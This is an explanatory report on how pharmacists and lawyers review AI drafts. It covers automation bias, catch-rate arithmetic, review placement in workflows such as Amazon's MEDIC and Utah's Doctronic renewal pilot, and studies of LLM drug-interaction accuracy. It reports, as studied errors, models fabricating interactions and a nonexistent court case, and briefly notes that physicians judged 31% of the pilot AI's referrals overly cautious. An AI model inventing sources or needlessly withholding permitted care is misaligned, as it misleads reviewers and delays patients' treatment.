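# Human review of AI output in pharmacy and contract work: where the check sits, how it is audited and what reviewers catch

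## What the reviewer is there to catch

In post-output review, a qualified person checks an AI model's output before anyone uses it. In pharmacies and law offices, the model is often a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. Its draft may be a warning flag on a prescription, a list of drug interactions, the directions for a medicine label or a marked-up contract. A pharmacist or lawyer reads the draft, makes any needed corrections and approves it before the medicine goes to the patient or the contract goes back to the other side.

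Zhang, Le and colleagues (2026) note in *The Risks to Patients Associated with Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in Pharmacy* that many pharmacy tools count as "human-in-the-loop", meaning that a pharmacist must validate the output before it takes effect. They worry that pharmacists who already face a stream of electronic alerts will end up just "pressing go". They also found little detailed research on the risks to patients from AI in pharmacy practice. Of the 265 papers they found, published up to March 2025, that mentioned any such risk, 181 gave it two sentences or fewer and only 18 gave it half their length or more.

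### A list of drug interactions

*Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how several people handle each prescription at Amazon Pharmacy. At data entry, a technician retypes the prescriber's instructions, which are often abbreviated or full of jargon, into standard wording that a patient can follow. A mistake at this step can kill the patient, as in the paper's example of methotrexate directions changed from "once weekly" to "once daily".

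Next, a pharmacist does the clinical review, checking the patient's details, the drug, the directions and possible interactions with anything else the patient takes. If something is wrong, the prescription goes back for correction and the pharmacy counts a near miss, which is an error caught and corrected before it reaches the patient.

Staff then prepare and label the medicine. Before it leaves the pharmacy, a pharmacist compares the filled product with the prescription by eye, a step called medication product verification. A randomised trial, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, tested AI help at this step.

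Clinical review includes checking lists of drug interactions. Suppose a 74-year-old woman takes warfarin, which thins the blood, and two drugs for high blood pressure, lisinopril and amlodipine. Her doctor now prescribes co-trimoxazole, an antibiotic, and the model returns two warnings about the four drugs. The first, that co-trimoxazole with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding, is true and important. The second, that lisinopril and amlodipine are unsafe together, cites the amlodipine package insert, but the insert contains no such warning and doctors routinely prescribe the pair. The list also omits the combination of co-trimoxazole and lisinopril, which can raise potassium in the blood to dangerous levels, especially in older patients. The pharmacist reviews this list while other prescriptions wait, and can approve it with a button.

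### A marked-up supply contract

In contract work, an organisation that signs many similar contracts often keeps a playbook, a written list of the terms it accepts, its fallback terms and the terms it refuses. When the other side's draft arrives, someone compares it with the playbook and produces a mark-up, a copy showing every proposed deletion and insertion, usually with comments in the margin. A lawyer approves the mark-up before it goes out, and the exchange repeats until the parties agree. Someone with authority then signs for the organisation, which binds it to every clause, including any overlooked in review.

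In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer buys components on the supplier's own form of contract, and a model edits the draft to fit the manufacturer's playbook. The playbook sets 60 days to pay as the preferred term and 30 as the minimum. The supplier's draft allows 20, and the model correctly changes this to 60. It also rewrites the clause on the supplier's liability, although the original wording already met the playbook, and supports the change with a margin comment citing a court decision that does not exist. The model misses a sentence in a schedule of technical specifications at the back that allows the supplier to raise prices on 14 days' notice, which the playbook rules out. The lawyer reviewing the file sees two marked edits and about thirty unmarked pages, one of which contains the price term.

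### Errors in the draft and errors in the review

A false alarm is a problem listed in the AI draft that does not exist, such as the supposed danger of combining lisinopril and amlodipine or the supposed defect in the liability clause. A miss is a real problem missing from the draft, such as the potassium risk or the price increase. A fabrication, often called a hallucination, is a statement in the draft with no basis in the source, such as the package-insert warning or the court decision. One line can be both a false alarm and a fabrication, as in the pharmacy case.

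AI reviews of real prescriptions can include invented drug interactions. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran a small open-source model on 213 outpatient prescriptions from a Chinese teaching hospital. For 42 of them, the output contained a statement that contradicted the package insert or established clinical guidance, and 16 of those statements were drug interactions that the insert did not contain. When the researchers supplied the model with the relevant insert text, the 42 fell to 10. Eight of the remaining 10 were interaction errors, so the fix worked least well on the kind of output that the pharmacist in the example has to approve. The true counts were probably higher, because the researchers judged only explicit statements of a problem and did not count invented reasons for passing a prescription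 as safe.

Reviewers can also make two kinds of error. A commission error is accepting incorrect model output, as when the pharmacist calls the doctor to have the lisinopril stopped or the lawyer sends out the needless rewrite. An omission error is overlooking a problem because the model did not flag it. False alarms and fabrications lead to commission errors, and misses lead to omission errors. Believing a fabricated reassurance is a commission error, but it has the same consequences as an omission error because the reviewer overlooks a problem.

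Commission errors long predate language models. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a hospital case in which a pharmacy worker accepted diltiazem, a heart drug, in the order-entry system instead of Dilantin, a drug for seizures. A nurse later noticed that the automated dispensing cabinet's display did not match a handwritten entry on the patient's medication record, but trusted the cabinet.

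A reviewer corrects a commission error by overriding the model, which means rejecting its flag or suggestion. A pharmacist can check a false alarm because it names two drugs and makes a claim about them that can be looked up. A miss leaves nothing on the screen to question, so the pharmacist has to do the work the model was supposed to save. Four drugs make six pairs, of which the model flagged two, and the dangerous pair is among the other four. Ten drugs make 45 pairs. A lawyer looking for a miss has to read the thirty clean pages against the playbook.

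Unflagged items are prescriptions, clauses or documents in which the model reported no problem. They can easily be most of the work. When given the insert text, the model flagged 77 prescriptions in the Chinese hospital's sample and left 136 unflagged. Liu and colleagues warn that busy pharmacists may check the unflagged ones less carefully.

An experiment supports this worry, though it tested conventional prescribing alerts. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, had 120 senior medical students prescribe in a simulated system. The students overlooked a planted prescribing error in 49.1% of scenarios without alerts, and in 77.8% when alerts were running but the one for that error failed to appear. False alerts had a larger effect, raising wrongful rejections of a safe medicine from 7.4% to 64.3%. Bad advice therefore increased wrongful rejections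 more than omissions, but omissions were already common without alerts, and there is no cue to reduce them. The omission figure is harder to interpret because every scenario with a missing alert also contained a false one. Some students may have dealt with the false alert, assumed they had found the problem and stopped looking.

### Automation bias

The usual explanation for both failures is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's advice instead of checking for oneself. The user treats an alert, or the absence of one, as if it were the check. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the concept to aviation research. Lyell and colleagues use the definition from a 1996 chapter by Mosier and Skitka, who described automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

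Researchers had mostly studied automation bias separately from complacency, the failure to monitor an automated system closely enough. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both and proposed a single model based on attention. They argue that complacency appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A dispensary with a queue at the counter fits that description fairly well.

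In the systematic review *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) brought the idea to healthcare. They screened 13,821 papers from many fields and kept 74. They found that most of the research showed better overall performance with decision support, but complained that people often failed to recognise the new errors that came with it. Task experience, trust in the system, confidence, workload and time pressure all affected the bias.

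All of this predates human review of language model drafts. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis written with guidance from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that automation bias persists with new AI tools. They report that evidence of it in tasks assisted by generative AI has accumulated since January 2025, and that its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability.

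In one experiment, 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they thought well of AI. Annotation differs greatly from dispensing, but the finding about effort is a concern for anyone designing an approval screen, since approval may take one click while a correction may take a phone call to the prescriber. Many people also suspect that fluent, confident prose makes reviewers more likely to accept wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats this as plausible but identifies no study that tested it directly.

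### Counting what gets through

The catch rate is the share of the model's errors that the reviewer finds and corrects. With it, the basic sum is short:

errors that escape = outputs × model error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Take 1,000 outputs of which 5% are wrong. That makes 50 errors. A reviewer who catches 70% of them corrects 35, and 15 escape.

A better model may not reduce escaped errors in proportion to its lower error rate, because reviewers may catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. Halving the error rate to 2.5% would leave 25 errors, of which seven or eight would escape if reviewers still caught 70%. But Lyell and colleagues point out that highly accurate automation is known to increase automation bias, so that people are worse at noticing when it fails. If the catch rate fell to 40%, 15 errors would escape (25 × 0.6), as many as before the model improved. The 40% is an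 invented figure, and the real size of the effect will differ from one workplace to another.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer never makes anything worse. Reviewers can damage correct output, by overriding a true warning or by "fixing" a clause that was fine. That adds a second term:

errors added = outputs × (1 − model error rate) × share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils

In the same example, 950 outputs were correct before review. A reviewer who wrongly changes 1% of them adds about 10 errors, which raises the total from 15 to about 25.

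Estimating the catch rate requires an independent answer key or seeded errors, because an error that everyone overlooks in ordinary work leaves no record. Seeded errors are known errors placed among real or test items to see whether the reviewer finds them.

A catch rate should also be compared with the unaided baseline, which is how well the same kind of reviewer does the same task without the model. Without that baseline, nobody can tell whether the model and reviewer together do better than the process they replaced. The baseline can also change over time. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced.

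The Chinese prescription study contains every quantity in the sum. Two junior pharmacists, with one to two years of experience, reviewed 213 prescriptions. One pharmacist reviewed each prescription with the model and the other reviewed it without. Senior pharmacists determined the correct answers. Without the model, the juniors found 34 of the 62 inappropriate prescriptions, a baseline of 55%. Including false positives, they misjudged 37 of the 213. The model alone misjudged 15, all false alarms. The pharmacists who reviewed its output dismissed 10 of those and accepted five, a catch rate of two-thirds. They also overrode one correct warning, which brought the total to six wrong results, fewer than either the model or the pharmacists produced alone.

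That is a good result for draft-and-approve, but it covers only half of the reviewer's job. With the insert text supplied, the model missed none of the 62 inappropriate prescriptions, and the sample contained no clinically significant drug interaction, so neither pharmacist had to find a problem that the model had failed to report.

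## Where to place the pharmacist's check

Whether a pharmacist can find a problem that the model missed depends on where the check sits. A pharmacy can have the model draft text for a technician and a pharmacist who both handle every prescription. It can put the model's notes beside the patient's chart, or use the model to select which orders the pharmacist reads. It can also let the model act and have someone review all or a sample of its decisions afterwards. Each arrangement roughly saves more professional time than the one before it, but a human sees fewer of the problems the model missed.

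### A draft ahead of two people

Amazon Pharmacy uses a system called MEDIC ("medication direction copilot") at the data-entry step. Pais and colleagues published a description of it in 2024, so its language model is several generations old, but the workflow would be much the same with a newer one.

When a technician opens a new prescription, MEDIC suggests patient-friendly directions, which the technician can adopt, edit or ignore. Whenever the technician types or edits, a flagging function compares the new text with what the prescriber wrote. If the prescriber ordered one tablet and the technician types "take two tablets", a warning appears before the technician has finished the line. The pharmacist then does a clinical review of the completed directions and sends them back to the technician if they need correcting.

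The pharmacist sees every prescription, flagged or not, and can reject any of them, so two people see any error MEDIC misses. Only the pharmacist is likely to catch some errors. If a technician types "once daily" for methotrexate when the doctor wrote "once weekly", the flagging function should catch it. But if the doctor wrote "once daily" by mistake, MEDIC has nothing to flag, because it extracts what the prescriber wrote and the typed text matches. Unless the pharmacy's drug database lists a frequency for methotrexate, someone has to know that a daily dose is dangerous.

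MEDIC does not compose directions freely. A set of rules tidies the prescriber's text, and a small language model picks out its parts: the verb, dose, route, frequency and any extra information such as "for pain". A final program assembles the parts into a sentence, filling some gaps from the drug database. At that last stage, MEDIC withholds its suggestion if:

- a part conflicts with the database, such as the verb "apply" for a tablet;
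- one part has several values, as in "one tablet in the morning and two tablets before bedtime";
- there is a dose but no verb, for drugs whose directions need one;
- there is no frequency;
- there is no dose for a tablet or capsule.

These rules blocked about 20% of suggestions in testing, a figure that Amazon rounded heavily for confidentiality. They also account for MEDIC's lead over its closest rival, a model trained on 1.5 million of the pharmacy's past directions. On 1,200 test prescriptions, the rival made 1.51 times as many errors as MEDIC of the kind that would cause a near miss. On the prescriptions where MEDIC offered a suggestion, the rival made only 0.58 times as many of these errors as MEDIC. It did worse overall because it also produced confident directions for the hard prescriptions. A technician who gets no suggestion has to read the prescription and type the directions,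 which is probably what should happen with a hard one.

The five rules can only stop a draft that is incomplete, contradictory or in disagreement with the database, so a wrong but complete instruction can pass all of them.

Amazon then replaced its existing software, which combined rules and machine learning, with MEDIC and compared the results before and after. Near misses involving directions fell by 33% (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%). The share of prescriptions that received a suggestion rose by 18.3%, technicians' adoption of suggestions rose by 28.5%, and edits after adoption fell by 44.3%. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate MEDIC's effect from the effects of other changes over the same period, and near misses can fall either because fewer errors are made or because fewer are caught. Similarly, higher adoption and fewer edits could mean that the model was better or that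 technicians had begun to read its suggestions less closely.

The flagging function caught 95.1% of 795 past direction errors, though it did not match that figure in live use. Pharmacists had already found all 795, so the test could not show whether the function would help with errors that pharmacists overlook. Amazon's feedback process also misses errors that people overlook. Suggestions go into a queue for specialist review when technicians decline them or edit them heavily, or when a pharmacist later sends the prescription back, so a wrong suggestion that both the technician and the pharmacist approve never enters the queue.

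Two people in the process does not guarantee two independent checks. A technician who types directions from scratch has to read the doctor's instructions, but one who is given an AI suggestion can accept it without reading them. The pharmacist may then be the first person to properly compare the directions with what the doctor wrote.

### A note beside the chart

Hospital pharmacists often review all of a patient's medicines together, and the problem may be in a kidney test or a diagnosis instead of the wording of one prescription. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) drew up two ways of adding a language model to this work in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*. They start from the usual sequence, in which a doctor sees the patient and updates the electronic record, and a pharmacist then reads the orders and chart and contacts the doctor about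 any problem.

In the "co-pilot" workflow, the model reads the record, summarises the patient's information, reviews the medicines and writes a note if it finds a problem. The pharmacist reads the note and decides whether to raise the problem with the doctor. The pharmacist also has the full chart and every order, and can dismiss the model's concern or add others. They can therefore catch a problem the model misses, provided they still read the chart.

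That condition can easily fail. Because the model writes both the summary and the note, a potassium result left out of the summary will probably be missing from the reasoning behind the note too. A pharmacist who reads the summary instead of the chart cannot notice the omission. Because the model writes a note only when it finds a problem, the absence of a note starts to look like a clean result. In this arrangement, the 74-year-old on warfarin and lisinopril, whose AI draft omitted the potassium risk, is safe only if the pharmacist reviews her medicines without waiting for the model to flag a problem.

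UC Davis Health uses a cautious version of the same idea for paperwork. Before insurers will pay for certain drugs, its specialty pharmacy has to send them evidence from the patient's chart, a process called prior authorisation. In *AI Frees Specialty Pharmacy Staff for Patients* (Steinzor and Mitchell, 2026), the pharmacy's David Mitchell explains that AI summarises chart notes in response to the insurer's questions, while staff choose which data to include and submit the request themselves. He reports fewer denials and less staff time per request but gives no figures. Outside prior authorisations, his department has not used AI in clinical decisions. Having staff choose the data has some value as a check, since they have to act on the material before it can go out.

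AI notes beside the chart do little for an understaffed pharmacy. The pharmacist has as many charts to review as before, plus the notes. Any time saved comes from faster searching, and the pharmacist can save much more only by skipping the independent reading that makes the arrangement safe.

### Reading only what the model flags

Ong and colleagues propose their other workflow for hospitals with too few pharmacists or no trained clinical pharmacists. The model screens the orders and flags those in which it finds a problem. A pharmacist then reviews the flagged orders and contacts the prescriber where necessary.

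For a highlighted order, the pharmacist can do everything the co-pilot workflow allows. Other orders go ahead without a pharmacist's review. If the 74-year-old took no warfarin and the model did not raise its false alarm about lisinopril and amlodipine, her order would not be flagged. The pharmacy would then miss the potassium risk, and a doctor, a nurse or the patient would have to notice it.

Screening therefore depends almost entirely on the model's miss rate, which varies widely with the task. In the Chinese outpatient study, when the model was given the insert text, a pharmacist reading only the prescriptions it flagged would have read 36% of the total, including all 62 inappropriate ones. Ong and colleagues used 40 much harder hospital cases, with a median of 13 medication orders each. The model alone caught 52% of the errors that could cause serious harm, while pharmacists working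 with it caught 66%. If the model had been screening those cases, nearly half of the serious errors could have gone through without a pharmacist seeing them.

Both figures have limitations. The hospital cases were tested with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has long since replaced with much stronger models, and the study had no group of pharmacists who saw only flagged orders. The perfect outpatient score comes from only 62 real problems. When a test finds no misses among *n* real problems, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is roughly 3/*n*, which is almost 5% here. A pharmacy with 1,000 inappropriate prescriptions a year could therefore still send out nearly 50 of them without a pharmacist seeing them.

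A pharmacy can set the model to flag more orders, which reduces misses but gives pharmacists more to read. It can also have a pharmacist read a random sample of the unflagged orders. This will directly protect few patients, but without it the pharmacy has almost no way to learn what the model misses.

### Letting the model act first

On paper, Utah has gone further than screening. Doctronic, a telehealth company, uses AI there to renew existing prescriptions under an agreement in which the state suspends enforcement of certain licensing rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out a plan to move physicians from checking before each renewal to checking afterwards. The parties signed in October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026.

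A patient proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle. The system looks up the current prescription in a national database. The patient then answers questions about the reason for the drug, how well it is working, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any laboratory tests that were due. The system can renew prescriptions for about 190 permitted medicines, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. Requests outside its guidelines go to a physician.

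Under the agreement, review then has three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of the cases that the system passed to a human.

At every stage, AI-generated renewals arrive marked as such, and the dispensing pharmacist can refer any of them to a Doctronic physician. Once physicians stop reviewing in advance, the pharmacist becomes the only professional who is sure to see a routine renewal before the patient takes the medicine. The patient's usual prescriber may not know about the renewal, and Drug Topics (2026) quotes a concern that other prescribers would have to go looking for the information. The check has therefore partly moved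 from Doctronic's physicians to the pharmacist on duty at the local pharmacy, who has to fit it into the time available.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* covers the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the others, the physician asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The AI declined to renew the remaining 28% of requests and referred them to a physician, for reasons that included complications or the need for new laboratory work, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. Physicians considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious.

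At those rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommended renewals. The first physician would question about 65 of them, and about 22 would satisfy neither physician. Review in advance would stop those 22 before they reach the pharmacy. Reviewing every case afterwards would find them, but the patients may already have the tablets. A 10% sample would be expected to include about two of them. The difference between full review and sampling matters because Fierce Healthcare reports that the company samples 10% of cases in the second phase, while the signed agreement requires review of every case.

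The agreement figures are also weaker evidence than they look. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals. The second physician looked only at cases that the first had questioned, so an error that the AI and the first physician both accepted counts as a success. The physicians judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered. If the AI did not ask about a symptom, or the patient forgot to mention a drug, the reviewer lacked that information too.

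Access to the patient's medical record would help with that last problem, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to make it a condition of the pilot. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state medical board, lists enhancements to the pilot that include better record access and continuity of care, outside validation of the reported data, and the removal of one drug from the list. The slides also note that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This suggests that the AI's decisions are typical of clinicians' decisions, but it provides little evidence about rare dangerous ones.

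The state has reported no serious safety incidents. In *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy described the disagreements between the system and its physicians as carrying at most "minor-to-moderate risk". It also noted that an outside team had found potential weaknesses when users deliberately tried to manipulate the system, and that robust evidence of benefit did not yet exist. Even 250 patients without a serious error in the first phase would be limited evidence of safety, because by the same rule of thumb as before, that result is compatible with a true rate of about 1.2%, or one patient in 83.

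In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, arguing that patients who keep renewing a drug without assessment may stay on outdated or poor treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a licensed physician reviews every refill. This answers the objection only until that phase ends. News From The States reported that the state could change or cancel the pilot if the pilot missed its safety benchmarks.

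ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that on 6 July 2026 physicians were still reviewing every order and the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The agreement's initial 12 months were due to end on 24 October and could be extended once, by up to a year. Earlier that month, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic among the state's pilots. Utah had by then approved three more, covering first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that these too could eventually run without human review.

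### The older interaction alert

Hospitals and pharmacies had automated checks long before language models. When someone enters an order, a conventional alert system checks each pair of drugs the patient would be taking against a table of known interactions and displays a warning if the pair is listed. Many such systems take little account of the dose, the patient's test results or whether the patient has taken both drugs safely for years.

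The result is many warnings that are true in general but irrelevant to the patient. Ong and colleagues cite reports that physicians override as many as 95% of safety alerts. Much of this comes from alert fatigue, in which people who see many irrelevant warnings learn to dismiss them quickly, including the rare important one. But a high override rate does not prove alert fatigue. If only five alerts in 100 matter, a careful doctor should override the other 95, and a careless doctor might also override 95 but keep the wrong five. Only a review of the overridden alerts can distinguish the two doctors.

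Still, the old alerts do some good. Ong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 68 trials in which decision support of this kind improved prescribing behaviour by 4.4% (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 6.2%). The alerts are also predictable. A drug pair in the table triggers a warning every time, and a pharmacist can find out which pairs the table omits. Nobody can inspect a language model's omissions in that way, and a model can also invent an interaction and give a plausible explanation for it, which a lookup table does not do.

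A language model can read the kidney results and the clinical notes, so in principle it can drop the irrelevant warnings and keep the one that matters. But it can also add many new warnings. In the hospital cases, the experts recognised only about 35% of the problems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised on its own. A pharmacist who has to dismiss two out of three notes will probably begin to skim them, and even skimming a note takes longer than closing an alert box.

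MEDIC makes simple rules more useful by applying them to the model. Conventional alerts interrupt busy staff, but when one of MEDIC's five rules is triggered, the model gives no output and the technician carries on with the ordinary task.

### Choosing by risk, volume and staffing

Having the AI draft directions before a technician and a pharmacist check them suits high-volume work with a narrow, standard output. More than 98% of the directions in Amazon's data were single-line instructions, which is why five simple rules could filter them. This arrangement also needs a pharmacy that already employs both people. If management removes the technician because the drafts are good, the pharmacist's check becomes the only one.

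The case for showing the AI's output as a note beside the chart is strongest for patients who have failing kidneys, take many medicines or take drugs such as warfarin, where one missed problem can be fatal. The pharmacist sees everything and can use the model as a second opinion, but staffing has to stay at about the level it would need without AI.

The argument for screening depends on what it replaces. In a hospital where no pharmacist would otherwise have read the orders, a model that finds half of the serious errors is a large improvement, even with its false alarms. If pharmacists used to read every order and now read only the flagged ones, they lose the chance to catch the other half. A manager could describe both changes as "AI-assisted medication review", so it helps to ask who read the unflagged orders before the model was introduced.

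Acting first and reviewing later is easiest to defend for stable, long-term treatment, where most errors do their harm slowly enough for a reviewer to call the patient back. Access to treatment also matters, because a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets when no doctor is available comes to harm too. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, thinks the pilot deserves thoughtful consideration given the shortage of prescribers in rural areas. But the pilot's list of permitted drugs includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and reviewers checking a monthly sample may find a mistake with these only after the patient has started bleeding.

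A pharmacy can use different arrangements for different prescriptions. It could let routine renewals through and check a sample later, but send every prescription for blood thinners, methotrexate or a patient with poor kidney function to a pharmacist. The split should be based on the drug and the patient's condition rather than the model's own confidence, because in Amazon's test the rival model's reported confidence was misleadingly high on the prescriptions it handled badly.

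## How to check an AI drug-interaction analysis

Under any of these arrangements, a pharmacist will at some point have to decide whether an AI-written list of interactions is correct and complete. This is easier if the pharmacist knows roughly how the software made the list, because each stage of that process produces its own kind of error.

### From medication list to advice

A typical system works in four stages. It takes the patient's medication list, usually from the pharmacy or hospital record, and searches drug labels or an interaction database for passages about those drugs. A language model then reads the passages along with the patient's details and decides which combinations are a problem. Finally, it rates the severity of each problem and suggests what to do. Some systems skip the search and rely on what the model learned in training.

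The medication list given to the model can be wrong. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, ran a model on patient records from north-west England and had an experienced clinician evaluate its output. One woman with type 1 diabetes had no insulin on her record, probably because a hospital supplied it, and the model recommended starting insulin urgently. A 95-year-old man seemed to be taking two blood pressure drugs of the same class, but according to a note, one was a temporary substitute while the other was out of stock. An interaction check can overlook an interaction when the list omits a drug, or raise a false alarm when the list includes one the patient no longer takes.

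The model also made mistakes about what was in the tablets. Monomil XL is a brand of isosorbide mononitrate, a heart drug. The model treated it as containing clopidogrel in one case, as a calcium channel blocker in another and as an opioid in a third. Any interaction based on one of these mistakes would be a fabrication, even if the rest of the reasoning was sound.

The search can fail too. Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026) worked with US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) staff to build *FDARxBench*, a set of 17,223 questions from 700 drug labels. On questions that needed only one section of a label, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 82% correctly when given the correct passage, 54% when given the whole label and 29% when given no label. The best search method found 58% of the needed passages with its first result and 81% with its first ten. The questions covered labels in general, and a model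 wrote and marked them. GPT-5.2 is no longer current, but a stronger model still cannot use a passage that the search failed to find.

If the model doesn't search, it relies on its training text. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) found that general prose mentions a drug's benefits about twice as often as its safety limits, and that models follow this pattern. The study covered contraindications (reasons a patient should not take a drug) but not interactions.

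The model may know the right facts but apply them badly at the reasoning stage. Normand and colleagues counted 178 failures. Only 25 were factual errors, and in the other 153 the model failed to fit its knowledge to the patient or to the way British healthcare works. It often mistook two strengths of the same tablet for an accidental duplicate when the doctor had combined them to reach a dose that no single tablet provides, even though the researchers had warned it about this in its instructions. They conclude that better reference material would not fix most of its errors. Reference material does help with fabrications, but in Liu and colleagues' Chinese outpatient study, most of the fabrications that remained concerned interactions.

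A model can identify a real interaction and still give dangerous advice. The NHS model correctly flagged that a patient was taking methotrexate with naproxen, a painkiller that can interact with it, but recommended withholding the methotrexate without consulting the specialist who had prescribed it. This could have caused a serious disease to relapse. The model had been instructed to give specific actions, and the researchers suspect that this made it overconfident.

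### How accurate the models are

*Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models* (Blotske, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 750 scenarios that pharmacists had reviewed. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and MedGemma-27B, a small medical model from Google. The first two date from 2024 and are long superseded, and MedGemma-27B is far weaker than the best current models. None could look anything up.

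In the first test, the models had to judge whether a proposed severity category for the interaction between two drugs was correct. They scored 50% to 61%, and guessing would score 50%. They were right 82% to 87% of the time when choosing which of two drugs interacted with a third, and 69% to 80% of the time when finding the one interacting pair in a list of four to six drugs. They missed about 20% to 26% of the pairs that patients should not take together at all, according to the results table (the paper's discussion gives 24% to 30%). One missed pair was co-trimoxazole and spironolactone, which can raise potassium dangerously, much like the pair missing from the 74-year-old woman's list.

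The list test was easier than real work in one respect, because every list contained an interaction and the models were told to look for exactly one. The test therefore could not measure how often the models would flag a safe list. Blotske and colleagues took their answer key from the database of conventional software, and they note that such software finds every interaction in its own database.

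In a more recent test, reported in *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, Huang, Sun and Liu (2026) gave five models 100 whole prescriptions from the question bank of a Chinese pharmacists' competition. The prescriptions contained 270 known problems, 33 of them interactions. The researchers ran the test in April 2026 through the models' public websites, with internet access on.

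| Model version | All 270 problems found | 33 interactions found |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 70% | 61% |
| DeepSeek (deepseek-chat) | 65% | 39% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 57% | 73% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 52% | 30% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o-mini) | 45% | 30% |

GPT-4o-mini was nearly two years old when tested, so its last place is weak evidence about OpenAI's current models. Kimi K2, from 2025, has also been superseded. The name "deepseek-chat" refers to whichever model DeepSeek was serving at the time, while the Qwen and Doubao versions were fairly new. Qwen beat Kimi by only four of the 33 interaction items, which may be chance. Still, a model's overall score is a poor guide to its interaction score, so a buyer should ask for the interaction score separately. The researchers did not count false alarms, so a model that warned about everything would have scored well.

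The NHS study is the most realistic of the three, but it covers whole medication reviews, not just interactions. It used gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, without giving it a reference source to consult. Newer models have since overtaken it. Of 277 patients, 206 had a problem that needed action, and the model flagged all of them. It also flagged 12 of the 71 who had none. But its output was fully correct, with the right problems and a suitable action, for only 130 patients (47%).

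For 28 patients, everything the model reported was correct, but it missed something else. A pharmacist who checked only the reported problems would have confirmed them all without finding what the model missed. The clinician judged that following the advice without review would have caused mild or no harm in about 92% of the failures. In one failure, the model advised stopping verapamil immediately without finding out why the patient was taking it, which could have caused severe harm.

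There is some reason to doubt the perfect detection rate, because a single clinician marked the cases while able to see the model's answers. The clinician agreed with the model's yes-or-no verdict for 95.7% of patients, but the researchers estimated from repeated runs that the model would match its own first verdicts only about 88% of the time. They interpret this gap as a sign that the answers influenced the clinician. A clean result can also be partly luck, since in repeated runs the model again cleared patients it had first cleared only 63% of the time.

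None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do much better. A pharmacy needs to know which model its product runs, because many products use small, cheap ones and accuracy figures for another version may not apply.

### The pharmacist's steps

The following order is a suggestion based on these failures. It is not a professional standard.

1. **Confirm that the medication list is complete.** The pharmacist compares the list the model received with what the patient actually takes. That includes the new prescription, hospital-supplied drugs, over-the-counter medicines and anything the patient has recently stopped or paused. It helps to turn brand names into ingredients at this point. Often the only way to settle a doubt is to ask the patient.

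2. **Look for interactions before reading the model's list.** The quickest start is to check the new drug against each existing one. With ten existing drugs that makes ten pairs, compared with 55 for the whole list. The older pairs still need a check if nobody has done one. Conventional interaction software can do much of this, provided the pharmacist enters every drug. The pharmacist notes the findings and only then opens the AI draft.

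3. **Check each reported pair in an independent reference.** This means a current label or a maintained interaction database. Asking the same model again does not count, because it can repeat its mistake. If the draft quotes a passage, the pharmacist should find it in the original and make sure that it concerns the right drug. The NHS model warned of muscle damage in a patient on low-dose atorvastatin and amlodipine, but the clinician noted that the interaction matters only with simvastatin or high-dose atorvastatin.

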